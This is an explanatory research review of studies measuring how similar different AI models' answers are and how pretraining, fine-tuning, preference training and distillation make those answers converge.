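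The requests were designed to provoke disagreement, and many were slanted towards one value to make them harder, so the count doesn't measure how often assistants disagree in normal use. In another test of values, *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer gave the same answer slightly more often (76.8 per cent of the time) than models from different developers (72.2 per cent).

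### Recognising a model by its writing

Assistants from different developers write differently enough for software to tell their answers apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The differences are hard for people to see. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time when choosing between two models.

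To find out what gave the models away, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained the classifier again on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers reworded by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
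| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of what distinguishes the models is vocabulary, since the classifier did well even when the words were in random order. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude used "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps, because GPT-4o put more text in bold and under headings. Translating the text into Chinese hardly reduced accuracy, even though it removes every English word, so the models must also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. Summarising the text discards most of that detail and reduced accuracy sharply, though it stayed well above chance.

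Sun and colleagues also tested a classifier on answers from an assistant it had not been trained on, so it had to assign each answer to the most similar model from its training. It assigned 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. An assistant can therefore have recognisable habits and still sound more like ChatGPT than like any other model in the comparison.

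### Content and form measured separately

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* separates the content and style that an embedding score mixes, using 25 measures that range from shared phrases to the use of headings. The 18 models are mostly small open-weight ones, plus three inexpensive commercial models, and each gave at least 30 usable answers to 279 requests. The study's scale from 0 (random pairs of answers) to 1 (repeated answers from one model) comes from this formula for normalised similarity:

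N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here each D is an average distance between two answers. D_intra is for answers by one model to the same request, D_inter is for answers by two different models to the same request, and D_random is for random pairs from the whole collection. For embeddings, these were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91 (0.905 with unrounded distances). The table compares this with some measures of form.

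| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening ("Certainly!") | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing ("I hope this helps") | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The last four rows are yes-or-no measures, so the distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. Only one answer had a stock opening in 6.8 per cent of pairs from the same model and 32.4 per cent of pairs from two different models. Models were also closer in content than in wording. BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words, had an N of only 0.341.

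The gap between 0.905 and 0.115 is larger than the real difference. Drawing the random pairs from all the requests inflates N for embeddings but not for stock openings, which depend much more on the model than on the request. For stock openings, random pairs differ about as often as pairs from two models, so N is near zero almost regardless of how far apart the models are. The researchers treat N only as a way to rank the measures.

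The distances are safer to compare. The embedding distance is 1.7 times as large between two models as within one, and disagreement over stock openings is almost 5 times as large. The stock-opening measure can still miss differences in form, because "Certainly!" and "Great question!" both count as stock openings.

The same team checked the measures against human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and 0.140 (not statistically significant) with the ratings of form. Sentence-by-sentence matching correlated better with meaning (0.606), and whether both answers used lists correlated best with form (0.590).

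One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but their average ratings were 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The first answer was long and divided into sections, while the second was short and plain. The first correctly said that the two end points have one connection each, but the second said that every point has two.

The study is small, and two features affect its correlations. The raters agreed much less about meaning than about form, which limits how well any measure could match their ratings of meaning. The researchers had also edited some answers to vary the form while keeping the content, so form and meaning may have been less closely linked than in ordinary answers. Form still mattered to the raters' overall impression after the researchers controlled for meaning. A high embedding score is therefore weak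 evidence that two assistants sound alike.

### Why similar models are easy to identify

Similarity scores and classifiers use different features of the same text. In a hypothetical embedding with two numbers, the first reflects what the request calls for and the second reflects the model's manner. If model A's answer is (10, 1) and model B's is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because the large first number dominates. Subtracting the average of the two answers, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A classifier can learn to ignore the first number and tell the models apart by the second.

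In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) carried out this subtraction on real answers from eight model families. About half of their requests came from Infinity-Chat, the collection used in the hivemind study. A classifier given only the embeddings identified the family 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. When they first subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same request, accuracy rose to 83.8 per cent. This shows that the content shared by the answers had been obscuring the differences between the models. The method needs all eight answers, so it would not help to trace a single anonymous text.

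Small differences also add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 independent word choices, each 1.3 times as likely to come from model A as from model B. Together they favour A by 1.3 to the power of 20, or about 190 to 1. Real word choices are not independent, so the true odds would be lower. This accumulation explains how a program can tell the models apart when a human reader, who notices only a few of the cues, does little better than guess.

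The cues are also spread across several levels of the text. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the model family 81.4 per cent of the time using embeddings, vocabulary, grammar and layout together. They then had a model paraphrase every answer in full, cut words from the beginning and end, and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. The classifier still identified the family 55.9 per cent of the time.

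Some developers' models are much easier to recognise than others. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the developer behind a single story, news article or opinion piece, without examples or a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for no more than 35 per cent of those by the other eight developers' models. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

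Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Claude and Gemini may also have seen fewer texts labelled as the work of smaller developers, but that alone would probably lead to scattered wrong guesses, whereas they attributed Kimi's texts mostly to Claude. An experiment by Sun and colleagues makes distillation more plausible. They trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier then told the two apart 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent without this shared training and 50 per cent by chance.

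Distillation does not always erase a model's own habits. Modarres and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 4-billion-parameter model distilled from it, and their classifier distinguished the two 74.6 per cent of the time.

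## Whether models have grown more alike since 2023

Different developers' models may have been alike from the start, or they may have grown more alike with each release. Four studies compare older models with newer ones, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, report that different providers' answers have become more similar. Parikh finds a similar trend in some companies' models but not all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports that newer models repeat themselves more than older ones did but differ more from each other on most measures. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, find that newer models make a wider range of claims.

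| Study | What it measures | Models | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Embedding distance between answers from different providers | 68 from 12 providers, 2023–2026 | Prompts and requested settings |
| Parikh | How unusual a model's one-word answers are among all models' answers | 58 from six providers | Prompts and requested settings; in a second analysis, also small or flagship model |
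| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | 25 textual measures, within and between models | 15 open-weight models from five families, 2024–2026 | Prompts, settings, one model per family per year, roughly similar sizes |
| Wright and colleagues | Range of claims made by each model | 27 from four families, 2022–2025 | Topics, prompts and completeness of sampling |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies use different measures. The two that compare embeddings of whole answers both find that models have grown more alike. The substantive disagreement is over whether the trend holds across developers and extends to the details of what models write.

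### Distance between providers' answers

Patel and colleagues used two sets of prompts. One was the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test of creativity, which asked for original uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. The other was 100 requests from Infinity-Chat. Each model answered each prompt once.

The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped in order into nine bins of three. Releases were less frequent at first, so the early bins span more time than the later ones. Within each bin, they paired models from different providers and averaged the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two models' answers to the same prompts. They therefore compared each model only with others released around the same time. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the results:

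d = α + β·b

Here d is a pair's average distance, b is its bin number, from 1 to 9, α is the line's starting level, and β is the average change from one bin to the next. For the Alternate Uses Task, β was −0.01385, a fall of about 0.11 over the eight steps from the first bin to the last. The measured average fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the Infinity-Chat requests, β was only −0.00167, and the measured average fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the visible decline from 2025 onwards.

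Some companies release far more models than others. To keep the prolific companies from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each bin. The slope was negative every time, so the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a family.

The increase in similarity could reflect changes other than a convergence of ideas. The researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, and long lists may look alike because they cover many of the possible uses. Newer models also reason before answering more often, and in Parikh's tests such reasoning made one-word answers more conventional. Patel and colleagues name answer length and model size among the factors future work should check.

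### How repetition affects the distance

A single answer per prompt also leaves open whether different models' typical answers have moved closer or each model has become more repetitive. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that two models repeat themselves to the same degree. For any one prompt, the average similarities are then related by

S_between = S_within × c

Two models' answers can become more similar on average because each model has become more repetitive, even if their typical answers move no closer. If the average similarity between two answers from the same model is 0.80 for both models, and the cosine similarity between the models' average embeddings is 0.90, then the average similarity between answers from different models is the product, 0.72. If both models become more repetitive and the same-model figure rises to 0.90, the between-model figure rises to 0.81. The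 distance between the models' answers (one minus their similarity) falls from 0.28 to 0.19, although the cosine similarity between their average embeddings is still 0.90.

Someone who consults two assistants would get more similar answers in either case. But the remedy would differ, because in this example restoring the variety in each model's own answers would be enough to make the two models differ as much as before.

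There is evidence that individual models have become more repetitive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares one model per year from each of five families: Gemma, Qwen, Olmo, IBM's Granite and the Chinese GLM models. Each model answered every prompt many times, so the researchers could measure how much its answers differed. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them.

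### Closer in subject, further apart in detail

The same study found that the embedding distance between different models fell by 10.0 per cent, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. Reasoning can't explain this fall, because the researchers switched it off in models where it was optional. But the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures on which the distance between them changed significantly.

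| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Answer length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock openings | +85.1% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

Sentence-by-sentence matching compares each sentence with the closest one in the other answer. Two answers can therefore become closer in overall subject while making more different points about it. This measure agreed with human ratings of meaning better than whole-answer embeddings did, so the increase deserves some weight. But part of the increase may come from length, because when one answer is much longer than the other, many of its sentences have no close counterpart.

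The largest percentages are harder to interpret. Each year contributes only five models, which form ten pairs, so a change in one or two models has a large effect. Suppose all five models always close with an offer of further help, and then two stop. Six of the ten pairs now differ. If the other three stop a year later, the difference disappears. The distance between models can therefore grow temporarily because some make a change before the others do.

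The researchers judged significance by resampling the prompts, which shows that the changes would probably appear with other prompts of the same kind, but not that they would appear in other models. The model sizes also match only roughly. The Qwen models, for example, have 14, 14 and 9 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that embeddings miss some differences between models, but weaker evidence that models in general are moving apart.

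### Different trends at different companies

Parikh's score, the average surprisal of a model's one-word answers, is lower when other models often give the same answers. Comparing all the old models with all the new ones could mislead if more of the new ones came from companies whose models tend to give common answers. Parikh therefore looked for a trend within each company's line of releases, using 58 Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

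The correlation between release order and score was −0.27, which indicates a weak tendency for newer models to give more common answers. Shuffling the order of releases within each line would produce a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time. But the lines mix small, fast models with flagships, and the proportions change over time. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, well within the range of chance.

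That overall figure combines opposite trends. Gemini's score fell from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so its answers became about twice as probable among the other models' answers. The score also fell when only Flash models are compared. GPT's score fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the scores of Grok and Qwen fell too.

Claude's scores also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. They then rose to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, though Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the consensus at 1.35. Fable 5 departed from the consensus consistently rather than randomly, naming gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs.

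Without Claude, the correlation within model tiers is −0.40, which would be fairly strong evidence of a decline, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the results and treats it as exploratory. DeepSeek has no steady trend either. Its V3-0324 model scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, although both descend from the same base model. Much of the gap came from random variation among repeated answers, since V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03.

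The score therefore depends partly on repetition, as embedding distance does. It also compares every model with a collection of mostly recent models, which could make older ones look unusual. Parikh checked this by giving three release periods equal weight, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

These results are more compatible with those of Patel and colleagues than they first appear, because the average difference across 12 providers can fall even while one provider's models move away from the rest. The two studies still differ on how much of the trend remains after accounting for model type, which Patel and colleagues did not control for. Until someone repeats their analysis with that control, general convergence across developers is plausible but not established.

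### The range of claims within one model

Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They put each topic into 200 request templates, for example a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers. One model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and another helped to group those with the same meaning. Wright and colleagues then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology:

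D = e^(−Σ p·ln p)

Here p is each group's share of the claims, and the sum runs over all groups. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 70 per cent and the other three for 10 per cent each, D is about 2.6, equivalent to the variety of 2.6 equally common claims. The researchers also reduced the samples to the same estimated completeness, because a less thorough sample would miss more rare claims.

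Diversity rose across releases in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models, but not in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains. Wright and colleagues call the overall increase substantial, but they base this on a plot of diversity against release date and give no average rate of increase. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, so the researchers compared similarly sized models across releases.

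A web search still produced more variety than any model. The top 40 Google results averaged a diversity of 3,110 per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Giving models passages from search results increased their diversity considerably. The measure doesn't account for whether claims are true, so invented claims also count as variety.

Models from different providers could still be converging despite this increase, because each score describes only one model. Two models could each make a wider range of claims about the Berlin Wall and still make the same claims as each other.

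The increase seems to conflict with the finding that individual models have become more repetitive, but a difference in prompts probably explains this. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* measures repetition as the similarity between answers to an identical request, whereas Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different requests about a topic. A model could write nearly the same essay on democracy every time but give different facts when asked something else about democracy. Applying both measures to the same answers would show whether this explains the conflict.

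Another study shows why comparisons between generations need to use the same type of model. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs of news stories by 2023 models with paragraphs by newer ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types. Human-written paragraphs from the *New York Times* changed little between 2023 and 2025, so a general change in news writing is an unlikely explanation. But the older models were base models that continued a text, while the newer ones were assistants told to write as professional journalists. Post-training or the new prompt could explain the result as easily as a trend between generations.

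### A shared change of tone

Krishna and colleagues' persona rankings include only one earlier model, GPT-4o, so they can't show whether personas have converged. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026), which compares the tone of texts that six models wrote for a 2024 study with that of texts six newer models wrote from the same prompts. Each model wrote about 1,000 texts per topic on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation.

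Rudnicka and Juzek counted the 150 most common words in the texts on health misinformation and used principal component analysis to find the combination of word frequencies that varied most. This combination accounted for 37.6 per cent of the variation and largely separated old models from new. The older models used words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promote" more often, while the newer ones used more of "because", "truth", "real" and "but". Rudnicka and Juzek interpret this as a change from a formal, cautious manner to a more direct and argumentative one.

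Mistral Nemo was the only model in the newer group to fall on the older side, which fits its mid-2024 release. The researchers also ran the older Mistral 7B again, and its new texts were close to its original ones, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to come from when or how they generated the texts.

The models moved in the same direction, but their scores did not get closer together. On the analysis's scale, the six older models ranged from 5.28 to 10.79, a spread of about 5.5 points. The newer models, excluding Mistral Nemo, ranged from −11.34 to −2.14, a spread of about 9.2. The wider spread does not support convergence, but it is not firm evidence of divergence either, because the two groups come from partly different developers and the comparison here covers only one topic.

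Individual habits also changed unevenly. Contractions per million words rose from about 2,550 in Claude Haiku to 30,612 in Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1,085 in GPT-4o to 1,236 in GPT-5.4 Mini. Safety disclaimers at the start of a text became more common in Claude, reaching 46 per cent of texts in Haiku 4.5, but fell to 0.2 per cent in GPT-5.4 Mini.

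## How pretraining and fine-tuning produce similar answers

Early research linked repetitive answers mainly to RLHF. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with models after RLHF. RLHF made the models better at handling requests unlike those in their training data, but made their answers less varied. RLHF seemed a natural explanation because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable and all others less probable.

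But a comparison that starts after SFT can't show how much variety a model had already lost, or whether the base model favoured the same answers. Newer studies address this by using open models whose developers release a version after each stage of training.

### Repetition after each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 has its own base model, while Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. At each stage of training, they drew 50 answers to each of the hivemind study's 100 test requests and measured how similar a model's answers were to each other.

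| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers are already very similar after SFT and that later stages add only a little. DPO raised average similarity by about 0.03 in Olmo 3, which fits this conclusion, but by about 0.09 in Tülu 3. The smaller Tülu model scored 0.706 after SFT, no higher than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. This rough comparison suggests that most of that model's excess similarity appeared during DPO.

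The later stages hardly changed which requests produced the most repetitive answers. When requests were ranked by how repetitive their answers were, the rank correlation from one stage to the next was at least 0.87 in every model. DPO seems to have raised the general level of repetition without changing this ranking much.

The test leaves out base models, which often fail to answer a plain request. It therefore can't show whether supervised fine-tuning created the repetition or only made it visible.

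### Adding metaphors to the training data

To find out, Fortier and colleagues did their own supervised fine-tuning of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used metaphors because an answer like "time is a river" contains one image that a program can count. The topics were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

The researchers trained the model on 950 general examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no requests for metaphors, and 30 additional examples that showed it how to answer such a request. None of the 30 used the five topics or the images that the researchers wanted to count. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic.

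The model still favoured certain images. It most often used a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while its images for hope were more varied. On average, a topic's most common image appeared in 39 per cent of the answers on that topic. The 30 examples had taught the model a form of answer, so its preference for rivers most likely came from the base model.

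The next experiment added a single metaphor per topic and trained a separate model for each kind of addition. The metaphor's image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers when it was the topic's most common image, but in only 1 to 12 per cent when it was the sixth most common.

Metaphors about food had no such effect. One training example began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but the model never compared time to a sandwich and still compared it to a river in 48 per cent of answers. This happened even though the request in the training example was identical to the one in the test, and the model had gone through the training data 14 times. The result was the same when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set.

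However, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is true of a single example but not of repeated ones. They argue that even one copy is a generous test, because assistants agree on many answers that never occur in their fine-tuning data. This argument is reasonable for an unusual metaphor, but less so for a stock phrase that a commercial dataset may repeat thousands of times.

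### Favourites in base models

If the preferences come from the base model, a suitable prompt should bring them out without further training. Fortier and colleagues tested this on three base models. A plain prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt to imitate an assistant. The table shows the most common image on each topic with this opening.

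| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

All three models strongly favoured particular images for time, and they agreed on images for doubt and language. But post-training can change a model's favourite as well as expose it. The Olmo base model usually compared time to a thief, whereas the published sample answers from its three later stages all use a river. Post-training may therefore have replaced Olmo's image with the one that other assistants use. Llama's favourite image for language changed from a bridge to a map after the SFT experiment.

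The prompt also affects which answers a model favours. When Fortier and colleagues showed Llama three well-known metaphors before asking it about time, 82 per cent of its answers used a river. After three less conventional metaphors, about a library, a garden and a kettle, 27 per cent did. A base model seems to contain several sets of preferences, and the context determines which one appears.

The term "base model" also covers models whose training included some instructions, such as Olmo 3. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give similar answers, perhaps because it had seen more text of this kind. The experiment shows that strong favourites exist before post-training, but not that ordinary web pages produced them.

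### What "revealed, not introduced" means

Suppose that a base model continues a request as a helpful assistant would 10 per cent of the time, and as some other kind of text the rest of the time. Suppose also that it compares time to a river in 85 per cent of the assistant-like continuations and 5 per cent of the others. The river then appears in 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 5, or 13 per cent, of all continuations.

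Suppose that SFT makes the model answer as an assistant every time. The river's share rises from 13 to 85 per cent, although no training example mentioned a river. The training has revealed a preference that the model already had when answering as an assistant. If further examples about rivers raised the share to 95 per cent, they would amplify that preference. If training made the sandwich common, it would introduce a new preference, because the base model almost never used the sandwich in any context.

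One-word answers allow a more direct test of this account. For each of his 96 categories, Parikh took the answers that his 105 models gave most often (about six per category) and checked how probable each was under several base models. The base models gave the highest probability to the most common answer in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure unchanged at 68 per cent, but it raised the most common answer's share of the total probability of the six or so answers from 44 to 58 per cent.

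This is good evidence that base models already lean towards the answers assistants give. But the test compares only answers that are popular among finished models, so it would miss a base model's preference for any other answer.

"Serendipity" fits this account less well. Parikh asked Olmo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each training stage. The base model never gave "serendipity", but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent. DPO reduced this to 7 per cent and reinforcement learning to 2 per cent. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. That is many copies but only about 0.02 per cent of the data, whereas the sandwich metaphor needed at least 0.5 per cent of a much smaller set. In the tool-use examples, an imaginary random-word tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. SFT may have introduced the preference, or the base model may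 already have had it in a context that the test did not provide.

### Likeness to other developers' models

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models, so repetition and similarity between models could appear at different stages of training. Parikh measured similarity directly by scoring the one-word answers from each stage against those of the 105 models. The table shows the average surprisal in bits, where lower values mean more conventional answers.

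| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT made by far the largest difference in all three models, and in Tülu the later stages moved the answers slightly away from the consensus. Part of the drop at SFT occurs because the model learns to answer the question at all. A base model asked to name a tree may continue with something that isn't a tree. The probability test avoids this problem, so it is better evidence about preferences.

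Longer answers give a different result. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. DPO reduced the distance by almost a third, and the two models' wording and individual sentences also became more alike. One-word answers can't show this kind of change because they involve no choices about what to include or how much to explain. However, both models come from the same institute, so models from competing developers may converge less at this stage.

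In the same comparison, many of the differences in form between the two models, including their stock openings and closings, became pronounced during SFT. Later stages widened the differences in openings, closings and the use of headings, but narrowed the difference in how densely the models used lists. SFT can thus bring models closer in content while giving each a distinct style. The metaphor experiments provide little evidence about style because they counted images and did not measure tone. A habit such as opening with "Certainly!" could come from the example answers even if the river metaphor does not.

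### How the stage depends on the training data

The stage at which a base model loses variety can depend on its post-training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through separate lines of post-training. The Think version learns to reason before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured variety as the average embedding distance between a model's answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

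| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from a broader mix of sources. The comparison does not isolate the effect of those sources, because Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and recovered some of the variety Think had lost. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of models that wrote them.

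Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not bring the variety back, so the loss doesn't come from reasoning before each answer. Some of the loss was useful, since about 40 per cent of it on mathematics problems came from the removal of wrong answers. The other 60 per cent remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. In story writing, an AI judge preferred both trained versions to the base model more than 97 per cent of the time, although their stories were much more alike.

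A third line of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, and was rewarded mostly for results that a program can check. These models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average, though they solved far fewer mathematics problems than the Think version. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make answers uniform. This doesn't contradict what Kirk and colleagues found about RLHF, because RLHF rewards answers that people like, whereas these models were rewarded mostly for correct answers.

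*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) still attributes the loss mainly to preference training. Liu collected ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from Mistral 7B and from the SFT and DPO stages of Zephyr, an assistant built on it, and grouped answers with similar wording. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was zero for the base model, 1.5 per cent after SFT and 4 per cent after DPO.

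Those percentages represent three and eight questions. The average number of groups per question fell about equally at the two stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after DPO. The model's uncertainty about each next token supports Liu's conclusion better, because it fell more than twice as much at DPO as at SFT. In Tülu 3, however, only one question ended with a single group, and the answers became slightly more varied in wording after SFT. DPO evidently reduces variety in some training recipes, but these results do not show that it is the general cause.

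The studies also disagree about the remedy. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied SFT data would solve the problem, since the favourites come from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using example answers from more sources, but they expect this to slow the loss of variety more than it changes the final level, because Think and Instruct ended with almost the same variety.

None of these stage-by-stage comparisons includes a leading commercial model, because companies don't release the intermediate versions. The models tested have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Fortier and colleagues trained only an 8-billion-parameter model, on about a thousand examples. Commercial developers may use millions of examples and several rounds of human ratings, which could produce behaviours that these experiments would not detect.

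### What shared pretraining text can explain

Developers train their base models on much of the same web text, which is the simplest explanation for the models' shared favourite answers. This overlap could explain why base models from three developers all compared doubt to a shadow, and why Parikh's base models already ranked the most popular one-word answers highly.

It does not explain why a favourite answer becomes so dominant. Base training pushes a model to match how often each continuation occurs in the text. If writers in some context chose "oak" 31 per cent of the time, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would do the same. "Oak" makes up 95 per cent of assistants' answers, so either the training text is unusually uniform in the assistant's context, or later training has sharpened the preference. The probability test suggests that SFT sharpens it somewhat, at least in the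 larger Olmo model.

In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in pretraining text could not by itself predict where answers converge, which agrees with Parikh's result for single words. But Parikh used each word's overall frequency, and how often "river" completes the phrase "time is a" may matter more. Testing that would require searching the training text, which is possible for Olmo but not for most commercial models.

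Shared pretraining text also can't account for differences between models that have the same base, such as the gap between DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 in Parikh's scores. Most of that gap must come from their later training. Later training can also make models with different bases more alike, especially when their developers train them on answers from the same assistants.

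## Data, raters and AI judges that developers share

Competing developers keep most of their training methods private, but their models can learn from the same sources. A developer might train on answers from a rival's model, use the same AI judge as other developers, or hire raters with tastes similar to those of a rival's raters. Experiments have shown that training on the same answers makes two models more alike. Researchers have also measured preferences shared among AI judges and among human raters, but they have mostly inferred how these preferences affect finished assistants.

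### Training on a rival's answers

Some open developers document their use of distillation, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the models became hard to tell apart. Because the researchers chose the training data themselves, the experiment is evidence that such training causes resemblance. It doesn't show how often commercial developers distil each other's models.

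*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Any other developer that trained a model on those stories could give it the same habit.

Evidence about commercial developers is less direct. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total is about seven times the number of examples used for supervised fine-tuning of the conversational Olmo 3. A developer might discard many exchanges or use them for something else, but the alleged collection was large enough to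 influence a model.

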